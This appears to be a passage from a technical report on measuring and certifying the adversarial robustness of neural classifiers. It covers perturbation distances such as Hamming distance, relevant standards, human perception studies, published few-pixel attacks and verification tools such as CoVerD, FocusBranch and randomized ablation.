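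In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) allow one or two spelling mistakes per sentence and do not alter very short words or the first and last letters of longer ones. They chose these limits because people can usually read words with errors in the middle. For a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, a single well-chosen mistake cut accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The rule about short words protects "not", but not every word whose meaning depends on one letter.

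Sound needs a distance that takes account of volume. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording:

dB = 20 log₁₀ (max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

Their attack on a speech-recognition network needed an average level of −31 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation peak about 2.8% of the recording's peak. They compare this with the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The −31 dB figure measures what the attack needed and does not ensure that people hear the same words. The formula is a relative form of ℓ∞ distance and ignores timing, although a faint hiss is much easier to hear during a pause than under speech.

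Changing each frame of a video independently would ignore how objects move. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2020) instead measures perturbations of the optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each part of the picture moves between frames, and calculates upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius. Setting a required radius would still require knowing how much the flow can change in practice, for example because the camera shakes.

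### What standards and regulators ask for

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers the use of mathematical proofs to assess neural networks. It recommends that a robustness specification set bounds on the properties that can vary, such as the brightness of pixels. For a stability test, developers must state the range of inputs and outputs covered, but they choose the size of that range. The standard mentions rotating a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees, but only as an example. ISO developed the standard with the European committee responsible for AI standards, which also prepares standards to support the EU's AI Act.

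A companion standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, was still a draft in December 2025. In the draft, ISO (2025) recommends that developers describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations they expect, and justify the description. It suggests measuring adversarial robustness at a "fixed maximum input perturbation" but gives no value for that maximum.

The draft requires developers to justify their pass marks, such as the largest acceptable drop in accuracy (they "shall" do so), but only recommends that they justify the intensity of the perturbations (they "should"). The intensity needs justifying at least as much, because even a strict pass mark is easy to meet if the radius is tiny. The draft also lets developers who set no pass mark at the start define one later from the system's baseline performance, so a fragile network could end up with a lenient standard.

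European aviation has no settled method yet either. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026) describes a separate industry standard for machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, as still in development.

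EASA has worked with companies on how applicants could demonstrate robustness. In a project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, researchers applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a part will last. The properties they verified include stability, robustness and monotonicity, which means, for instance, that more wear never increases the estimated life (Cofer, 2023). The project's report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (EASA and Collins Aerospace, 2023), concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* also leaves practical ways of complying with the agency's guidance to further research. Applicants will therefore probably have to propose and defend their own radii.

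These standards sensibly set no universal radius, because a value that suits the distance to an aircraft would mean nothing for a ballot. A standard could usefully require developers to state which distance they use, its units, the radius, and the evidence for each.

### Whether real attackers make small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that attackers are seldom confined to small changes to a given input. They looked for realistic security problems in which an attacker must keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it. A spammer can write a new email instead of altering a particular one. An attacker can also try ordinary inputs until the network makes a mistake, without calculating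 any perturbation.

This is a strong objection to using a small ℓ∞ ball as a general model of security. If an attacker can choose any input that serves their purpose, proving robustness around a fixed set of test images offers little protection, and lowering the ordinary error rate may help more.

The ballot attack is a partial counterexample. The attacker cannot choose a completely different image, because voters expect an empty bubble, and the attack depends on the scanner detecting something that the voter does not notice. But this limit may be too strict. Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence that voters do not always check ballots that a machine has filled in for them. If voters are equally careless with blank ballots, a small visible smudge might work as well as an invisible pattern.

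Robustness to small changes is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient, when the attacker can make every change in the ball, because they can then exploit any failure inside it. An attacker who can edit an image file directly can make all of these changes. Robustness across the whole ball may not be necessary when it contains changes the attacker can't make. For example, if a malware detector fails only when someone removes a feature the malware needs to work, a malware author can't exploit that failure.

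Some reasons to study small perturbations don't depend on attackers. Those given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) include testing how a system behaves in the worst case and measuring progress towards human abilities. People do not mistake a cat for a lorry because of a faint pattern, so a network that does so has not learned to see as they do. This is a good defence of the research, but a developer who gives this reason cannot also present a robustness score as a measure of security.

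### When experts cannot name a number

Even people who know an application well may be unable to name a radius. This is one reason Bosman and colleagues prefer to measure the whole distribution of safe radii, though someone still has to decide whether those radii are large enough.

Without a number from an expert, researchers tend to look for a value that makes the experiment work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, says that too small a radius gives trivial results and too large a radius gives unrealistic inputs. The paper takes its radii from earlier research or chooses them by experiment. For a network called TaxiNet, it does use the task to set a limit on the output, which may change by up to 0.92, the network's typical error. This limit is reasonable for comparing parts of a network with the whole, but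 a safety limit should depend on how much error the aircraft can tolerate.

Experts may find it easier to judge specific failures than to choose a radius. In the ACAS Xu study, the developers said which measurements should stay fixed and experts then judged individual failures, so the developers did not have to name a radius in five dimensions. An engineer could do the same for other systems by finding the smallest changes that cause failures, converting them into feet, degrees or decibels, and asking experts whether such changes could occur and whether the resulting errors would matter.

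People who have already seen a failure may find reasons to dismiss it. In the ACAS Xu study, the condition on heading and speed came after the verifier had found failures in six clusters. The condition may well be right, but a fairer test would fix it first and then apply it to clusters or networks that the experts have not seen.

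## Hamming distance between images

The limit of 20 added features in the Android malware example restricts how many features an attacker can change. Hamming distance likewise counts the pixels that differ between two images, regardless of how much each one differs.

### What the distance counts

For two grey-scale images x and x′,

d(x, x′) = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write the Hamming distance as a sum that adds 0 for every position where the inputs agree and 1 for every position where they differ. This distance is a metric because it is zero only for identical images, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality holds because if x and x″ differ at some position, any third image must differ from at least one of them there. The distances from x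 to the third image and from the third image to x″ therefore add up to at least the distance from x to x″.

Hamming distance is not a norm, although many papers call it the ℓ0 norm. A norm doubles when the change doubles, but the Hamming distance is 1 whether a single pixel changes by 0.2 or by 0.4. The name ℓ0 comes from the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ over all positions, which approaches the number of nonzero changes as p approaches 0.

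For colour images, counting changed pixels gives a much larger ball than counting changed colour values. Each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image could take any of 16,777,215 other colours, so about 17.2 billion images differ from the original in exactly one pixel, but only 783,360 differ in exactly one colour value. A guarantee for k changed pixels also covers any k changed colour values, since these lie in at most k pixels. A guarantee for three changed colour values, however, covers only one changed pixel.

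Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, but *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* counts changed colour values. By the second method, changing all three colour values of 96 pixels counts as 288 changes, the same as changing only the red value of 288 pixels.

### The shape of the ball

Suppose an attacker may change k pixels of x. Once the attacker has picked the k positions, the reachable images form a box: those pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, and all others stay as they are in x. The perturbation ball is the union of these boxes, one for each choice of k positions. The number of choices is

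n! / (k! (n − k)!)

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this gives 784 boxes for k = 1, 306,936 for k = 2 and 80,007,984 for k = 3. For k = 26 there are about 3 × 10⁴⁸.

Each box is convex, but their union may not be, because the straight line between points in two different boxes can leave it. With k = 1, the union consists of line segments that meet at x, one for each pixel. Suppose x is all black, and we make one copy with the first pixel white and another with the second pixel white. Both copies are at distance 1 from x, but the image halfway between them has two grey pixels, so it is at distance 2 and outside the ball.

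Many optimisation and proof methods need a convex set. One option is the ℓ1 ball of radius k, which contains every grey-scale image with at most k changed pixels because no pixel can change by more than 1. A proof for the ℓ1 ball therefore also covers the Hamming ball. But the ℓ1 ball also contains images in which all 784 pixels have changed by k/784, so a failure in it may come from an image with far more than k changed pixels.

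Hamming distance also gives an attack no useful gradient. Once a pixel has changed, adjusting it slightly leaves the number of changed pixels the same, so the gradient is zero. The number drops only when the pixel returns to exactly its original value. By contrast, an attack can reduce ℓ2 distance gradually by shrinking every change. The network's scores still have gradients, which can help an attacker decide which pixels to change.

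### Where the count fits and where it misleads

Hamming distance suits changes that are large but confined to a few places. For example, a dead camera pixel may read as black whatever is in front of it, and a speck of dust may completely hide a handful of pixels. Hamming distance suits binary data even better, because if every input is 0 or 1, every change has size 1 and ignoring size loses nothing. In that case, Hamming distance equals ℓ1 distance and the square of ℓ2 distance.

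Hamming distance is a poor measure of faint changes across a whole image. Darkening a photograph by one grey level changes every pixel that isn't already black, so the distance can be close to its maximum even though nobody would notice the change. Moving the image slightly can have the same effect. Sharif and colleagues give two examples in which a slight rotation and shift of a CIFAR-10 image changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values.

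The just-noticeable-difference experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested whether the number of changed colour values determines how visible a change is. Forty-two people adjusted the strength of a change to a fixed set of values until they could just see it. They missed weak changes but noticed stronger ones to the same values, so visibility did not depend on the count alone. Position also affected visibility: when 288 red values changed in a photograph of a cat, the typical person noticed at 62 grey levels if the pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 if they were around the cat's eyes.

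*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives four reasons for using Hamming distance. One is that researchers prefer other distances mainly for technical convenience, because their attacks need gradients. This explains why Hamming distance has received less attention, but it isn't evidence that it suits any particular application.

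They also argue that an attacker who can only send images to a network and see its outputs would find it easier to change several pixels than nearly all of them. That is plausible if each change takes the attacker extra effort. But someone who can edit the image file can change every pixel as easily as one, and someone who puts a sticker on a real sign has little control over exactly which pixels it covers in the camera's image.

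Their other two reasons are that changing very few pixels is often enough to fool a network and that people tolerate such changes well. If both are true, the failures are clearly due to the network, and Hamming distance is a good way to find them. The maximum budget depends on how many changed pixels people tolerate.

### How many changed pixels people tolerate

To estimate how many changed pixels people can tolerate, Ruan and colleagues rely on an experiment in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). According to Ruan and colleagues, nearly all of the 349 participants recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of their pixels changed, and 90% recognised images with fewer than 14.29% changed. On an MNIST digit, these limits are 44 and 112 pixels.

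Only 184 of the participants saw digits with varying numbers of changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues had altered these digits to fool a network, turning each chosen pixel fully white. People named the correct digit 90% of the time when the share of changed pixels was below the 14.29% threshold, and 71% of the time when it was above. A separate group named unaltered digits correctly 95.3% of the time. The threshold may partly reflect the design of the attack, which changed two pixels at a time and stopped at 14.5% of the image. On an MNIST digit, this limited the attack to 112 pixels, or 14.29%.

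The study also varied how much each pixel changed. When pixels changed by at most 0.7 of the full range, people read the digits about as well as unaltered ones, but their accuracy fell to about 90% when pixels changed by the full range. The size of each change therefore affects how well people read a digit, but Hamming distance ignores it.

Participants in the study had to name the digit, not say whether they noticed a change, so Ruan and colleagues go too far in concluding that Hamming distance approximates human visual perception well. They also convert the percentages into 57 and 146 pixels for CIFAR-10, although the participants saw only handwritten digits. A bird a few pixels wide in a 32 by 32 photograph might be much easier to obscure than a digit.

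Even for MNIST, 112 pixels would be far too large a budget for a robustness requirement. In the relabelling experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, changing about 26 well-chosen pixels made people see a different digit in roughly half of the cases. Half of their algorithm's changes involved 25 pixels or fewer.

Sharif and colleagues made the same comparison within one study, using 75 MNIST digits and 201 participants. One group saw the original digits, another saw digits that an algorithm had altered to fool a network, and a third saw digits that a team member had edited by hand to fool both people and the network.

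| Digits shown | Average share of pixels changed | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 95% |
| Altered to fool a network | 4.90% (about 38 pixels) | 97% |
| Edited by hand to fool people too | 4.48% (about 35 pixels) | 3% |

The hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels, yet they reduced accuracy from 95% to 3%. The original label did not get a majority of people's votes for any of these digits. People's average confidence was still 4.19 on a five-point scale, compared with up to 4.47 in the other groups, so they were not just guessing.

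The results of Papernot and colleagues and Sharif and colleagues are compatible because they concern different kinds of changes. A pattern that fools a network usually looks to people like scattered specks, which they can ignore. A person who wants to turn a 3 into an 8 puts every changed pixel where a stroke is missing. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements do this. Suppose 20 particular pixels must change to turn one digit into another. If we choose 112 of the 784 pixels at random, the probability that they include all 20 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even if a billion other sets of 20 pixels would also work, a random choice would almost never include one.

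Average tolerance is the right guide to random damage. If a camera has 50 dead pixels in random places, a digit will almost certainly stay readable, and it is reasonable to expect a network to read it. But local robustness also covers the rare arrangements of changed pixels that turn one digit into another, so its budget must stay below the class-changing distance. The averages of 26 and 35 pixels are only upper limits on typical values of that distance, because neither study proved that its changes were the smallest possible, and some digits need fewer. A budget of a few pixels is therefore much easier to justify than one of 44 or 112.

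### How few pixels fool a network

Papernot and colleagues designed their attack to change as few pixels as possible. To make a network read a 0 as a 7, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how the network's score for each digit would respond to a small change in each pixel.
2. Find the pair of pixels that, when brightened together, most effectively raises the score for 7 and lowers the combined score of all other digits.
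3. Turn both pixels white.
4. Repeat until the network answers 7 or the budget runs out.

The attack reached the chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Changing about 26 pixels can be enough to change which digit people see. A radius of 32 pixels is therefore a bad choice, because for many images the Hamming ball would include real changes of digit. The network's mistakes still count as errors, since people could read most of the digits it misclassified.

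Later attacks needed far fewer pixels. In 2017, Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced an attack that changes only one. Ruan and colleagues cite this paper and one on traffic lights as evidence that changing a single pixel can change the output of several networks, including some trained on CIFAR-10. Their own attack changed an average of 2.62 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, the fewest of the methods they compared. Changing two or three of an image's 1,024 pixels will hardly ever change what it depicts, so the objection about changed labels has little force here.

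In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether such attacks work because they concentrate on a few places. They kept the total change within a fixed ℓ1 budget and limited how much each colour value could change. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an attack with an ℓ1 budget of 4, which it could use up on just four colour values, succeeded on 96.0% of images. With a cap of 16/255 on each value, the attack had to spread the same budget over at least 64 values, and it still succeeded on 92.7%.

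Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary network and dataset, capping the size of each change at 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. Results varied more for networks with adversarial training. The attack had to take the cap into account during its search. Cutting the largest changes down to the cap after the search gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower, which would have wrongly suggested that the attack needs concentrated changes.

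These experiments limited ℓ1 distance, so they do not measure how few pixels an attack needs to change. They do show that ordinary networks fail under faint changes to many values as well as under large changes to a few. Shirian and colleagues also describe SAIF, a 2025 attack that looks for changes that are both sparse and small. A guarantee for three changed pixels would rule out attacks that make large changes to up to three pixels, but it would not cover a faint change to 64.

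### Errors within about √n changes

Some of this fragility may be unavoidable. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that if inputs have n independent coordinates, then for any classifier with a small but fixed error rate, almost every input can be turned into one the classifier gets wrong by changing at most a number of coordinates proportional to √n.

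The proof uses a fact about high-dimensional probability called concentration of measure. Suppose the coordinates of an input are drawn independently, though not necessarily from the same distribution, and let p be the probability that the classifier gets an input wrong. Then

share of inputs within k changes of an error ≥ 1 − e^(−k²/n) / p

For this share to be at least 99% when the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, k has to be at least √(n ln 10,000), or about 3.03√n.

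| Number of coordinates (n) | Changes that are enough (k) | Share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 85 | 10.8% |
| 3,072 | 169 | 5.5% |
| 150,528 | 1,178 | 0.8% |

Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little. With 784 coordinates, reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises k only from 85 to 121.

Even when a classifier's errors are rare, most images can be a small Hamming distance from one. If a fair coin toss sets each of an image's 784 pixels to white or black, the number of white pixels has a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 14. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when an image has at least 425 white pixels, which happens about 1% of the time. An image with the average 392 white pixels is then only 33 pixel changes from an error. About 99% of images have at least 359 white pixels, so they are at most 66 changes away. These distances are small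 because the number of white pixels varies so little between random images.

The theorem shows that a nearby error exists, but not that an attacker can find it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) closes much of this gap with polynomial-time attacks on the same kind of input. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes the number of changes these attacks need as sublinear, which means that the fraction of the input they need to change approaches zero as n grows.

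The errors this theorem covers also differ slightly from adversarial examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues count x′ as an error if the classifier mislabels x′ itself, even if the correct label changed between x and x′. For MNIST-sized inputs, the theorem allows 85 changes, more than three times as many as can turn one digit into another. The nearby error could therefore be an image of a different digit that the classifier misclassifies, rather than an altered version of the original digit.

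The result is hard to apply to photographs mainly because it assumes that pixels are independent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and dependence can remove the effect entirely. If a single coin toss determined all 784 pixels, every image would be completely white or completely black. For a classifier that was wrong on the white image and right on the black one, the nearest error to the black image would be 784 pixel changes away. Real images are somewhere between full independence and full dependence, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether they are concentrated enough for a similar result to hold.

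## Computing how many pixel changes a network tolerates

A budget of a few pixels is easy to justify, but one must still check whether a given network tolerates it. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) shows a traffic sign that a network misreads after a single pixel changes. That altered image proves that the network's maximum safe radius around the sign is zero. Proving a safe radius of 2 takes far more work, because it requires ruling out a misreading for every pair of pixels and every pair of values they could take.

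### Searching every set of pixels

Ruan and colleagues built a tool, L0-TRE, that approaches the answer from both sides. It keeps a lower bound on the number of changes the network tolerates and an upper bound on the number needed to fool it, and the user can stop at any time and read off both. It works with the network's confidence in each class, a set of scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Starting at k = 1, it proceeds as follows:

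1. List every set of k pixels in the image.
2. For each set, try a grid of values. With a spacing of 0.25, each pixel takes four values, so a set of k pixels has 4ᵏ combinations. Run the network on all of them and keep the combination that most reduces its confidence in the original label.
3. Rank the sets by how much confidence they cost.
4. Check the label of the image from the top-ranked set. If the label is still the same, raise the lower bound to k. If it has changed, k changes are enough to fool the network, and the search is over.
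5. To get an upper bound, apply the changes from the top-ranked set, then add those from the next set, and so on until the label changes. Count the pixels that now differ from the original.
6. Trim this count by undoing changes one by one, as long as the label stays wrong.
7. Increase k by 1 and start again.

The table shows how many times the network has to run for one image, at four values per pixel.

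| Changed pixels (k) | 14 by 14 image | 28 by 28 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 305,760 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | 79 million | 5.1 billion |
| 4 | 15 billion | 4.0 trillion |

Ruan and colleagues went up to k = 3 on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, but only to k = 2 on full-size digits.

They also state that finding the maximum safe radius under Hamming distance is NP-hard. Their proof adds up the runs the grid search needs if k has to reach n. With grid spacing h, the total is (1 + 1/h)ⁿ, because each pixel either keeps its value or takes one of 1/h others. For an MNIST image and h = 0.25, that is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

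This shows that the grid search is impractical in the worst case, but it doesn't prove that the problem is NP-hard, because a faster method might exist. The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks for a different reason. When k = n, the Hamming ball is the whole box of possible images, and deciding whether a ReLU network keeps the same label throughout a box of inputs is known to be NP-hard.

### What the search found

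Ruan and colleagues ran the tool on 5,300 test images of 14 by 14 digits, using a network with 98.7% accuracy. For each image, they used the midpoint between the two bounds as their estimate. The first round took less than a tenth of a second per image and gave an average estimate of 1.97, within 7% of the final average of 2.1.

In Wu's account of the same experiments, the bounds for one image met at 3, and Wu explains that the network withstands any change to fewer than three pixels of that image. The figure of 2.1 is therefore the average of the smallest number of pixel changes that alters the label, so the network tolerated about 1.1 changes on average.

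That image was also the hardest case for the upper bound, which was 27 pixels after the first round and 3 after the second. Ranking pixels one at a time is a poor guide when their effect comes from changing them together.

Across seven other MNIST networks, higher accuracy did not go with higher tolerance. Two of the networks were less robust than two others with lower test accuracy.

The tool's average of 2.62 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 comes from only the upper-bound half of the method, stopped after k = 1, so some images might need fewer changes.

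Ruan and colleagues also tested five large networks on one ImageNet photograph of a kit fox. For AlexNet, the lower and upper bounds met at two pixels. They give a value of 15 for VGG-16 and call it the most robust of the five on this image. But after a single round, the lower bound can hardly be above 1 or 2. If 15 is the midpoint, as in the other experiments, the upper bound must have been 28 or 29, and the true value could be almost anything between the two bounds.

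### Two gaps in the guarantee

Ruan and colleagues state that once the lower bound reaches k, no change to k or fewer pixels can alter the label. This doesn't follow, for two reasons. Both are this report's own analysis, not published criticism, but readers can check them against the definitions.

**The grid can miss a failure.** Suppose a network misreads a digit only when one black pixel takes a value between 0.3 and 0.4. A search that tries 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 will never find the mistake. Ruan and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the network has a Lipschitz constant L. In ℓ2 distance, an image that lies between grid points is at most half a spacing away from one of them in each of the k pixels. The lowest confidence in the ball can therefore be below the lowest confidence on the grid by at most

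L · (h/2) · √k

For h = 0.25 and k = 2, the bound is 0.177 L. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative once L exceeds about 5.7.

The tool doesn't use this bound. It checks the label of a grid image without allowing for error. A sound check would require the margin at every grid image to be more than twice the error, because the original class's score can fall by the full error while a rival's rises by the same amount. At this spacing, no network with L above 2.8 could pass, since a margin cannot exceed 1.

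A finer grid would help, but it soon requires a lot of computation. If L is 10 and we want an error of at most 0.05, the spacing must be about 0.007, or 142 values per pixel. For k = 2 on a full-size digit, the number of runs then rises from 4.9 million to 6.2 billion.

Tolerance to a single changed pixel is simpler to prove, because the network can be run on every possible change without using a Lipschitz constant. An 8-bit MNIST image has 784 pixels, each of which can change to 255 other values, so this takes 199,920 runs per image. Covering every change to two pixels takes about 20 billion.

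**The set that costs the most confidence may not be the one that changes the label.** Take a network with three classes and two sets of pixels:

| Image | Original class | Class B | Class C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Original |
| Worst change to set 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Original |
| Worst change to set 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | B |

Set 1 lowers confidence more, so it ranks first. The tool checks the image from set 1, finds that it keeps its original label and raises the lower bound, even though set 2 contains an adversarial example. The tool can also miss an adversarial example within a single set, because it keeps only the combination of values that lowers confidence the most.

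The proof of the lower bound has the same mistake. It relies on the claim that if any set contains an adversarial example, the top-ranked set must change the label too, because it lowers confidence at least as much. This is correct for two classes, where the label changes exactly when the original class falls below 0.5, but it can fail with three or more, because a class at 0.4 may or may not still have the highest confidence.

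The shorter version that Ruan and colleagues published in 2019 still checks only the top-ranked set and leaves the convergence analysis to the appendix of the 2018 version. Wu's thesis repeats the inference that if the most sensitive set cannot change the label, no other set can.

Fixing the ranking would take almost no extra computation. The network has already calculated the scores of all classes for every grid image, so the tool could check every label, or rank the sets by margin instead of confidence. The grid error is harder to remove. Neither problem affects the upper bounds, because each comes with an image that the network misclassifies. The lower bounds are good evidence, since they come from a search through up to millions of altered images, but they are not certificates.

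### Checking many sets at once

A certificate has to cover every value of the changed pixels and every rival class. Ordinary verifiers can do this for a fixed set of pixels, because the reachable images then form a box. The difficulty is the number of sets, since an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) explains how an earlier verifier, Calzone, reduces the number of pixel sets it must check. If a network withstands every change to a block of pixels, it also withstands every change to any smaller set inside the block. Verifiers can often handle blocks much larger than k, the number of pixels the attacker may change. It is therefore enough to verify a collection of blocks such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them. Such a collection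 is called a covering design.

With seven pixels and k = 2, for example, there are 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three cover them all: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and a block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million of them. A covering therefore needs at least 1.15 million blocks, which is a lot of work but no longer impossible.

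Calzone tries to prove each block safe with a fast verifier, which is sound but loose. If the proof fails, it covers the block with smaller blocks and tries again. If the fast verifier fails on a block of only k pixels, a slower exact solver decides. Larger blocks mean fewer checks but more failures, so before this starts, Calzone tests 400 random sets of each size, up to 99 pixels, and uses the results to choose the block sizes that should take the least time.

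At k = 5, Calzone often failed to finish within five hours. Shapira and colleagues introduce CoVerD, a verifier that uses more efficient coverings with blocks of different sizes. On average, it verified robust images 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at k = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at k = 5. It also verified some images at k = 6, each within 42 minutes.

When CoVerD checks a block of 50 pixels, it still allows all 50 to change, although the attacker can change only five. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes this excess. Its verifier, like many others, calculates how far a weighted sum of pixel values can fall. If an attacker may change k pixels, the largest possible fall is the sum of the k largest falls that individual pixels can cause.

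In an example from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, three pixels can lower a sum by 11.55, 3 and 1.4 respectively. If at most two pixels may change (k = 2), the largest fall is 14.55. Letting all three change gives 15.95, which is only slightly larger, but the difference becomes large with 50 pixels. Replacing the Hamming ball with a scaled version of the ℓ1 ball gives 23.1, because the scaled ball allows all of the change to go into one pixel, moving it far outside its legal range. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that cutting off these illegal corners leaves exactly the convex hull of the Hamming ball, the smallest convex set that contains it.

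With the new calculation, CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. Without the covering, the calculation is usually too loose to prove robustness even to one-pixel changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, which classified 70 of 100 test images correctly, Calzone had shown that 61 images were robust to any one-pixel change, but the new calculation alone could not prove this for any of them.

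### How many pixels verifiers can now handle

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem more flexibly. In CoVerD, a block has to contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch can instead consider all attacks in which, for example, at least two of the five changed pixels lie in a block and the others can be anywhere. One successful proof then covers a huge number of sets. If the proof fails, the tool splits the block or fixes the position of one more changed pixel. It samples some cases beforehand to estimate which starting point will be quickest.

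Deng and colleagues first ran an attack and set aside the images on which it succeeded. At k = 5, this left 740 cases across 11 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, each with a 30-minute limit. FocusBranch verified 641 of them, CoVerD with the 2025 improvement verified 375, and the original CoVerD verified 100. Some of FocusBranch's gain comes from processing many checks in one batch, which the improved CoVerD cannot do. At k = 6, FocusBranch verified 367 of 646 cases.

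These success rates leave out the images that the network misclassified or the attack broke, so they are not robust accuracy. Over all 100 test images for each network, robust accuracy is at least the share that FocusBranch verified and at most the share that remained after the attack. The table shows the network with the highest success rate at k = 6 and the two with the lowest.

| Changed pixels (k) | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional |
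|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 91% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 81–82% | 54–60% |
| 5 | 67% | 47–68% | 32–54% |
| 6 | 55–62% | 13–59% | 4–47% |

For the first network, verification and attack give exactly the same results up to five pixels. For the Fashion-MNIST network at six pixels, they leave almost every case undecided. Budgets grow slowly because each extra pixel multiplies the number of pixel sets to check by more than 100 at this size. All these budgets are far below the 26 or so pixel changes that can turn one digit into another.

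The evidence for colour photographs is much more limited. Deng and colleagues tested only ten CIFAR-10 images, and only at k = 3. Five were misclassified or had known attacks, and FocusBranch verified four of the other five.

### Certificates from random samples of pixels

Calzone, CoVerD and FocusBranch analyze existing networks. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) instead build a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove. To classify an image, it repeatedly hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels and runs a network on those that remain, then returns the most common answer.

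A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is one of the pixels kept. Suppose the classifier keeps s of the n pixels and an attacker changes k. The share of votes that the attacker can influence is

Δ = 1 − (ways to choose s of the n − k unchanged pixels) / (ways to choose s of all n pixels)

If the winning class has more than half of the votes plus Δ, it still has a majority after the attack.

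For example, a classifier that keeps 45 of 784 pixels has a Δ of 38% at k = 8, so the winning class needs more than 88% of the votes to be certified. At k = 12, Δ is above 50%, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Keeping only 20 pixels would raise the largest possible certificate from 11 pixels to 26, but a network given so few pixels will misclassify digits more often.

Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST, compared with 4 for an earlier method that adds random noise to the image. On ImageNet, their median was 16 pixels, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Their MNIST classifier withstood attacks on up to 31 pixels in the median case, so its true median tolerance is probably between 8 and 31.

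*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends randomized ablation to guarantee that a label stays among the classifier's top few predictions. It also proves that its bound is almost the best possible for this method, and suggests that larger certificates may require information about the underlying network.

Each of these certificates holds only with a chosen level of confidence, as *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out. The formula for Δ is exact, but the vote shares are estimated from a random sample because there are far too many ways to choose 45 pixels to count every vote. At 95% confidence, a test on 1,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Verifiers like CoVerD and FocusBranch have no such error rate if their software and solvers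 work correctly.

Fixing the groups of pixels in advance can make the guarantee deterministic. Suppose 25 networks each receive a separate part of the image and vote on its class. Changing one pixel can then alter only one vote, which narrows the lead by at most two. If the winning class has 20 votes and its only rival has five, changing any seven pixels cannot change the result. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a later method by Levine and Feizi that also gives deterministic guarantees for Hamming distance.

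An 8-pixel certificate from ablation and a 5-pixel certificate from FocusBranch describe different classifiers, so the larger number is not necessarily better. The ablation certificate applies only to the vote, not to how an ordinary network would behave on the complete image. The vote also makes every classification slower, because the network has to run on many partly hidden copies of the image. That may be acceptable in a new system, especially for large photographs, where the deterministic verifiers have no comparable results. Even there, 16 pixels is only 0.03% of a 224 by 224 image.

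## From a Lipschitz constant to a range of outputs

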